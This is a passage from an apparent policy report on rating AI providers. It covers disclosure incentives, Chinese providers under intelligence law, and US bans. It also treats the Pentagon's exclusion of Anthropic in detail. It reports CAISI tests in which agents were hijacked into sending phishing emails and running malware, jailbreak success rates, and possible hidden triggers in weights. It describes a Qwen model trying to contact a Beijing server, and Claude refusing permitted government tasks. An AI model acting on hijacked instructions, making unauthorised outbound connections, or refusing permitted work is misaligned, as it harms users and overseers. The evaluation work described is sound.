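Leniency towards self-reported problems also works badly if the rater checks less at the same time. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the agency adopted its new approach alongside other changes that together cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%. The agency justifies the cut by pointing to reactors' improved performance over 25 years. AI providers have no comparable record, so a rater that is lenient about self-reported problems should put more effort into finding unreported ones.

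## Opaque providers and providers under a rival state's law

Some providers disclose so little that outsiders can't judge them. Others are subject to a rival government that could force them to act against their customers. A provider can have either problem without the other, though debates about Chinese companies often treat them as one. In the 2025 transparency index, DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored higher than France's Mistral and America's xAI. China's Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and xAI did not.

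An opaque provider can earn a higher tier by publishing more, but a provider under a rival state's law could publish everything and still be unable to promise that it would refuse an order from its government.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers can take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. Suppose providers' safety practices deserve scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but buyers can't see the scores. Buyers will treat every silent provider as a 50, the average, so any provider above 50 gains by proving its score. Once those providers have done so, buyers know that the silent ones average 25, so every provider above 25 gains by proving its score too. This continues until only the very worst stay silent.

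The argument holds only if providers can prove what they say or face a heavy penalty for lying, and if disclosure is not much of a burden. Buyers must also know that the provider has the information and notice when it says nothing. Knowing that the provider has the information matters less for safety tests than for most facts, because a test the provider never ran should worry a customer about as much as a bad result it hid.

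Cost matters a great deal. Suppose disclosing hurts a provider as much as losing c points would, and providers disclose if their score is above t. The silent ones then average t/2. A provider exactly at t does equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If c is 5, only providers below 10 stay silent, but if c is 40, every provider below 80 does. The silent ones then average 40, not far below the overall average of 50, so a buyer learns little from their silence.

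Buyers evidently don't put enough pressure on large AI companies to make them disclose fully. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members in the transparency index all scored in the middle, while IBM scored 95. They suggest that the Forum members want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

A rater should therefore interpret silence differently depending on the indicator. Suppose a rater thinks a provider is equally likely to be careful or careless, then finds that it has published nothing about who tested its model or where its training data came from. Naming the testers has almost no downside for a provider. Naming data sources can lead to copyright lawsuits, which is why many careful providers don't do it. The first two rows below are invented.

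| | Names of outside testers | Sources of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Careful providers that stay silent | 5% | 80% |
| Careless providers that stay silent | 90% | 95% |
| Probability that a silent provider is careful | 5% | 46% |

The last row comes from

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5% and 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%.

Silence about the testers is nearly decisive, while silence about the data hardly changes the rater's opinion.

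A rater can also give repeated silence too much weight. Ten silences of the costly kind would lower the probability to about 15% if they were independent. But a single company rule, such as Mistral's refusal to discuss its training datasets, may explain all ten. In that case they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays near 46%.

### Zero points or "unrated"

Many indices give no points for anything a provider doesn't disclose. This rule is simple and rewards disclosure, but it gives the same score to a provider that lacks a safeguard and one that has it but won't say so. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they reveal.

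A rater could instead publish a range. Take two providers in the scheme where the middle tier starts at 40 points and the top tier at 60:

| | Provider D | Provider E |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 35 | 35 |
| Points lost for known failings | 20 | 62 |
| Points that depend on undisclosed facts | 45 | 3 |
| **Possible score** | **35–80** | **35–38** |

If unknowns are scored as zero, both providers score 35 and land in the bottom tier. E belongs there whatever its undisclosed information would show, but D could belong in any of the three tiers, so "unrated" describes the evidence on D more accurately. D can also see from that label that it could improve its position by publishing, while E would have to change what it does.

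Weak providers may prefer to be unrated. Ten of the companies that the transparency index contacted have no score, which probably looks better to a casual reader than xAI's score of 14. An unrated provider should therefore get no more access than one in the bottom tier.

A rater can also combine the two methods by giving zero for missing information that is easy to disclose, leaving the points open for information that is hard to disclose, and using "unrated" only if the remaining range crosses a cut-off. D's range would be much narrower if most of its 45 open points were for easily disclosed information, such as the names of its testers.

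### Why a government's power over a provider matters

The case for distrusting Chinese providers by default usually starts with China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's security obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The words "in accordance with the law" formally limit the duty to cooperate, but a foreign customer has little reason to rely on that limit. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains that under this law, intelligence agencies support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests, which could cover commercial as well as military secrets.

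The secrecy duty also means that a provider that has never received a demand and one that complies with demands every week would both have to say nothing. A lack of known cases is therefore weak reassurance, and a provider's denial is not much better.

The location of the data matters as well as the provider's nationality. The US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws give the Chinese government wider legal grounds to access data that American firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work. An American provider with servers in Shanghai would therefore bring some of the same risk as a Chinese provider. A Chinese model can run on a server in Ohio without sending any data to China.

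The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China made a broader case in a joint report that November. They compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two committees expect models to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also suspect that the low prices are a commercial trap. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese providers keep prices low, but new licences already require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements.

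Some of the committees' evidence concerns a different danger. In South Korea, an attacker breached several banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is a reason to mark down DeepSeek for releasing a model that criminals can use, but a bank can't protect itself from similar ones by refusing to buy from DeepSeek.

The allegation that Chinese providers copied American models concerns the providers' honesty more than their government's power to compel them. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. If a company in any country used fraudulent accounts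 to collect the answers, as the House committees say some of the Chinese companies did, a rater could reasonably discount its other unchecked claims.

Unlike most risks, the risk that a state will force a provider to hand over files depends on who the customer is. A careless provider may leak anybody's files, but an intelligence service will demand only those it wants. The chance that the Chinese government would use its powers to read a town library's leaflets is negligible. The chance that it would use them to read a defence ministry's plans could be high, even if the provider has excellent safety practices and would rather not cooperate.

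### What the American tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

- **Agent hijacking.** Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.
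- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Political slant.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and iHLS, a security news site, reports that the slant appeared in both English and Chinese. Of the results, this slant most plausibly reflects the Chinese government's influence. Weak resistance to jailbreaks more likely reflects a lack of effort, since xAI's Grok 4.5 had the same problem in 2026 and nobody attributed it to American law.

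CAISI was not a neutral judge in 2025, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results may still be right, but a reader should separate them from his conclusion, which generalizes from tests of one provider to all foreign providers.

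CAISI's later findings have been more mixed, which is some evidence that it reports what it finds. In 2025 it found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but about eight months behind on tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them private. This gap is a good reason to discount DeepSeek's unchecked capability claims, but it has nothing to do with who governs DeepSeek. The V4 Pro evaluation covered only capability and cost.

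CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is harder to fit into a general case against Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and kept the most effective one for each kind of task and each route, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American models.

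GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing dangerous requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for a web browser's software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

The safeguard comparison somewhat favours the American models. CAISI tested them as the public receives them, with whatever extra filters their providers had added. It ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, so it did not test any filters on Z.ai's service. CAISI cautions that tests of that service might give different results, but its set-up is realistic for a customer who runs the weights.

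A joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The strongest American models got much further on average, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do. The assessment is preliminary and covers few benchmarks.

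These tests are evidence about how the models behave, not about whether Chinese agencies read what customers type. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the 2025 tests on downloaded weights too. The argument about data in China rests on the law and on where the servers are.

### What the bans cover

Most early bans kept a single provider, DeepSeek, off government devices. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists several American bans, and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) adds those in New York and Tennessee. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) describes the South Korean ban. The broadest ban is an exclusion order that the US Department of Homeland Security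 (DHS) published in October 2026.

| Who imposed it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Information Systems Agency | January 2025 | Access to DeepSeek |
| US Navy, NASA and Commerce Department | 2025 | DeepSeek on government devices |
| South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | February 2025 | DeepSeek on government computers |
| Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee | 2025 | DeepSeek on state devices or for state staff |
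| US Department of Homeland Security | July 2026 | Purchase and use of DeepSeek products by federal civilian agencies; other companies' products built on DeepSeek |

The DHS order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek. It excludes national security systems, which come under other authorities. An agency can ask for an exception if, for instance, it could not otherwise carry out a critical task. DHS will review the order every year.

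Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The service stores data in China, collects personal details when users open accounts, and could pass an official's prompts to the Chinese government. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. DHS also says the models themselves may contain malware or security holes, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

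The order covers more than those reasons do. It includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek, even though such a product might run entirely on an American server. After the order came out, the Canadian provider Cohere called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions apply to models running on their own computers.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House committees go further and recommend barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

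Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a product's name doesn't reveal where its model came from. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model is built on. Anysphere, an American company, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ministry that wants to exclude Chinese models would therefore have to make disclosing a model's ancestry a minimum requirement for every provider, including American ones.

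### The case against distrust by default

When customers run a Chinese model's open weights on their own machines, the provider never receives their data. DoorDash, the American delivery company, authorises several Chinese models and treats everything they produce as untrusted. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Uren finds the House committees' warnings about security "a bit handwavy", because AI systems from any country may have flaws that are hard to detect.

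These precautions don't make a model trustworthy. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the provider published, but not that the file is harmless. Researchers can search open weights for hidden triggers but cannot rule them out. Running a model on an American server doesn't correct slanted answers about Chinese history.

An experiment by Cohere shows why containment matters. In October 2026, Cohere ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on its own systems and asked it to write a rule for catching malware. The model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, and Cohere's restrictions blocked it.

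The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers saw no sign of spying. If Alibaba trained the model on exercises that routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model may have learned to save them there. The researchers complained that Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, had steered the model towards the behaviour without measuring how often it occurred. The innocent explanation seems more likely than spying, but a customer whose network let the model's message through would have sent data to China either way.

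A Chinese provider that publishes little about safety may still have legal obligations in China. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies.

These duties can change what providers release. In October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot then reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models. This helps the general public, but the worry about compulsion remains, because a government that can make providers remove hacking abilities can also make them hand over data. The institute's reviewers described deferring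 entirely to the government on existential safety as "complete passivity".

**Companies outside China also have bad safety practices.** The three failing grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index went to an American company, a Chinese one and a French one. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than the American company xAI, so a rater who judged safety by nationality would have ranked them in the wrong order. Nationality still predicts the scores to some extent, since the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The grades also don't measure how a provider would respond to an intelligence agency.

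**Blanket exclusion removes the reward for disclosure.** Suppose a Chinese provider would have to spend $2 million to document its safety tests and have an outsider check them, and would earn $10 million from reaching the middle tier. The work is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of winning promotion. Under a ban that no evidence can lift, the chance is zero, so the provider saves its money and outsiders learn less about models that private companies continue to use. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have all published summaries of their training data under EU law, which suggests Chinese providers will disclose when a foreign market requires it.

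**Customers outside the United States can say the same about American law.** With its Fable 5 order, Washington cut foreign customers off from an American model overnight. Under China's draft rules, Beijing could similarly restrict overseas use of models it considers "world-leading". A hospital in Brazil therefore has reason to worry about both governments. Anthropic could tell its customers about the order, but Chinese law would require a provider to keep an intelligence request secret. A rater can account for this difference with a neutral criterion that doesn't name China, by asking whether a government the customer distrusts could secretly compel the provider.

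Excluding Chinese models is also expensive. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American usage went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Using an American model through its provider's service can cost up to 30 times as much as using an open-weight model. The House committees agree that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.

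### Hosted services, downloaded weights and critical systems

Each argument is stronger for some uses than for others. In the table, critical systems are those, such as power grid controls, whose failure could endanger lives or essential services. These systems are assumed to run on the customer's own machines.

| Argument | Hosted in the rival state | Downloaded weights | Critical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
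| **For distrust:** the government can demand customers' data | Strong | Weak if the customer blocks outgoing traffic | Weak if the customer blocks outgoing traffic |
| **For distrust:** the model may have hidden triggers | Applies | Applies, though researchers can inspect the weights | Strong, because one failure could be disastrous |
| **For distrust:** the model gives slanted political answers | Matters for news, teaching and research | The same | Seldom matters |
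| **For distrust:** the government can cut off supply | Strong | Affects only new versions | Affects only new versions, including security fixes |
| **Against:** customers can run and inspect the model | Doesn't apply | Strong | Not enough alone |
| **Against:** providers have safety duties at home | Little help against state demands | Some help against misuse | Little help against sabotage by the state |
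| **Against:** providers elsewhere also get failing grades | A reason to test every provider | The same | The same |
| **Against:** exclusion removes the reward for disclosure | Weak, since disclosure can't remove the legal risk | Strong | Moderate |
| **Against:** American law raises similar worries abroad | Strong for customers outside the US | Weak | Affects only new versions |

By default, a ministry should not send a hosted service anything that the provider's government might want, whatever the provider's safety grade. For leaflets it is about to publish anyway, the ministry can use the cheapest provider that writes them well. For confidential files, the default should hold however much the provider discloses, because the provider can't change the law it operates under.

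Downloaded weights should have a separate tier. A ministry can judge them by the same tests as any other model and require that they run on its own machines or with a host it trusts, with no outgoing connections. Under those tests, GLM-5.2 would gain points for resisting hijacking and lose points for building exploits when asked. The ministry should also check the model's factual answers on subjects where its maker's government has a known position.

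Excluding a provider under a rival state's law is easier to justify when its model would help control a power grid. Neither inspection nor testing can rule out a hidden trigger, and a rival government has an obvious motive to put one there. The savings from a cheaper model are tiny compared with the damage a blackout would cause, so even a very small probability of sabotage would be too high.

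## A government bars a domestic provider: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also bar their own country's providers. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over two limits on military use of the company's Claude models. As a buyer, the department in effect demoted Anthropic from near the top tier to the bottom in about a week. Judges have since disagreed about whether the department was allowed to do this.

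### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic with some of its most sensitive work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, its usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the government's records from the time contain no supply-chain concern about the company.

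In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both limits were only contract terms, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce its policy by technical means.

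On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a government that feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to force that supplier to keep serving its military.

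Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that he was having the company designated.

### The formal finding and the removal order

Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. He found that using Anthropic's products created a supply-chain risk, that excluding them was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's offices to remove the products from all their systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using the products in defence work.

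Hegseth's announcement had gone further, barring anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The narrower ban applies to companies through a standard contract clause that prohibits them from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract".

Contractors may therefore have to find out where they use Claude, including inside other companies' software, report this to the government, and stop using it if told to. The National Law Review adds that many have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether the clause covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, so some contractors may remove Claude completely.

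The effects spread beyond defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March because challenges under § 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

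| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| **What they might do it to** | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
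| **Court** | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Must the supplier have bad intent?** | Yes | No |
| **Ruling on the designation** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act and doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

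She also found the evidence weak. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access its models once they are on military systems, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it, and other software suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

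Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. On 4 March, the day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin did not stop the Pentagon from choosing another supplier.

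The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, with no bad motive. The majority found that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the law looks at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The paper was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

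The majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved these problems. One such case, described in the California record, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model.

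Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would limit "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive, subversive acts, because a general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the words before it, in this case "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is automatically a supply-chain risk.

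The wording of the statutes can explain the courts' disagreement about intent, but not their disagreement about retaliation. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept working with the company through years of public advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin thought the timing and the officials' words showed that there was a link. Michael mentions both the contract terms and the publicity in his memo, so it is hard to know whether the Pentagon would have gone as far if Anthropic had refused quietly.

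Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant this one because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no reported decision by early December. Until the court decides, the exclusion under § 4713 still binds contractors, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

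### Why the top safety grade did not help

Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index four months after the Pentagon excluded it. The index's reviewers assess how carefully a company handles severe risks, so they may count it in a company's favor when it refuses to supply a model for a use it considers unsafe. A military buyer needs a product that will do what commanders require, and may consider the same company unreliable because of that refusal.

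The government's best argument is that a buyer must know a product will work when needed. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology, or set conditions on its use, can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, an officer under attack could have had to wait for the company's response.

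The limits also matter to the Pentagon's suppliers, many of which develop weapons. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that if neither the Pentagon nor those suppliers can use Claude for what they need, Anthropic is a risk to the supply chain.

This is a good reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to remove it from everything else. A buyer can plan around a limit written into a contract. Unexpected refusals of permitted tasks are more dangerous, but the Pentagon can look for them by testing the model on realistic prompts, as it already does.

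Critics reply that the government can use the label to punish a supplier for its safety limits. The majority's reading might also cover a cloud company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

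The exclusion could also make providers less candid. Anthropic told its customer which tasks it thought Claude couldn't yet do safely, and it lost its place as a supplier. A competitor with the same doubts now has a reason to accept the contract and say nothing, which would leave the military with an equally unreliable model and no warning.

A more precise label, such as "not available for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance", would avoid some of this harm and give contractors the information they need. "Supply-chain risk" suggests sabotage, which § 4713 does not require on the majority's reading, and a hospital that sees the label could wrongly conclude that Claude is unsafe for summarising patients' notes. Officials now also use supply-chain powers against Chinese providers such as DeepSeek, so the same kind of label can refer to very different problems.

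### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off everyone who used the two models, including Americans, whereas the Pentagon's order mainly affected companies doing defence work.

The suspension lasted 18 days. For a customer that needs a model all year, that is

18 / 365 ≈ 4.9%

of the time. A contract promising 99.9% availability would allow less than nine hours of interruption a year, so this one suspension used up nearly 50 years' allowance.

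A rater should record such a suspension under supply and leave the provider's safety grade unchanged unless the government shows that the provider did something wrong. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter did not show this. Useful indicators would be whether a single government can stop the service overnight, how often this has happened, and whether the provider helps customers switch to an alternative. An 18-day gap is a nuisance for someone using a model to write leaflets, but a hospital using one in urgent care would need a tested replacement, even if the provider had excellent grades.

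### What a fair exclusion requires

**Notice.** Anthropic knew from 24 February that Hegseth might designate it, but saw his reasoning only after it sued. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. She relied partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit about the technology company Hesai. That ruling requires the government to share its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before labelling an organisation a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

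In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company could respond after the decision rather than before it, because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Urgency can justify pausing sensitive uses at once. But the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have taken a few days to hear from Anthropic before making the decision final. Anthropic could have used that time to correct the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off during an operation.

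Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his own office had taken over that job for AI. He was therefore assessing a company while negotiating with it. A buyer should have different people handle assessment and negotiation, because a negotiator who also assesses the provider can threaten a bad grade to get better terms.

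**Less severe measures.** The Pentagon could have declined to renew its contracts or, as Lawfare suggests, told its main contractors not to use Anthropic on particular projects. It could also have tried to exclude the company through the ordinary procedure for contractors. Lin found no sign that officials had seriously considered any alternative. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" would avoid a slow, expensive review of every system that used Claude. It added that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. That may be true if the Pentagon had publicly called Anthropic a threat to national security, but it could have said only that the two sides disagreed about terms.

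Anthropic had 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and its response did not change the finding. A company excluded under § 4713 also has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). That court agreed to hear the case quickly but refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The court ruled on the petition 200 days after Anthropic filed it. The 180-day removal period, counted from 5 March, had ended more than three weeks earlier, on 1 September, so even a victory would have come too late to prevent most of the disruption.

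The designation has no end date, and the Pentagon has published no conditions for lifting it. Lin read one government filing as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February would not alone have spared Anthropic the designation, because officials would still have feared hidden changes to the model. In November, however, Michael said the reason for the designation was Anthropic's terms of service. The company therefore can't know whether new terms would be enough to get it lifted.

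The Fable 5 suspension ended much faster because Anthropic could agree to conditions. The Pentagon could likewise set conditions for Claude, such as guaranteed uninterrupted service for every use outside the two limits, a maximum refusal rate on permitted tasks, and time to test each new version. Anthropic could meet these conditions without giving up either limit, and the Pentagon could still use another supplier for the two excluded uses.

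## Who should rate providers, and who should pay

The Pentagon official who assessed Anthropic's risk was also negotiating its contract. An auditor hired by the provider has the opposite incentive, because it may lose future work if its report is harsh. Everyone who could rate AI providers has some interest in the result, so whoever designs the tiers has to decide which interests to accept and how to limit their influence.

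### Five kinds of rater

| Who rates | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to enforce | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | None | Complete | Immediate | Can change its own practices | The rater is the provider |
| A non-profit index | Fairly high | Public documents and voluntary answers | Months | Publicity | Donors' priorities; reliance on providers for access |
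| An accredited private auditor | Depends on who hires and pays it | Deep, if a law or contract grants it | Weeks to months | None, unless a regulator or buyer acts on the report | Hope of repeat business |
| A government body | High from companies, lower from politicians | Deep, if a law compels it | Usually slow, but fast in an emergency | Fines, bans and conditions | Political pressure; lobbying; officials who want jobs at providers |
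| An insurer or large buyer | Has its own money at stake | Whatever it can negotiate | Fast for important customers | Higher premiums or lost sales | Wish to sell the policy or get a cheap product |

None of the five is good at everything. Toh and Jain compare three of them for the related task of assigning AI systems to tiers of customer access. They consider self-assignment fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent evaluation body that publishes its criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the protocols that computers use to communicate.

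Even a non-profit can depend on the company it investigates. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The credits were worth about as much as a whole audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this dependence softened METR's findings, but a company that can refuse the next request for credits has some power over its investigators.

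### What happens when the rated company pays

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

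Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

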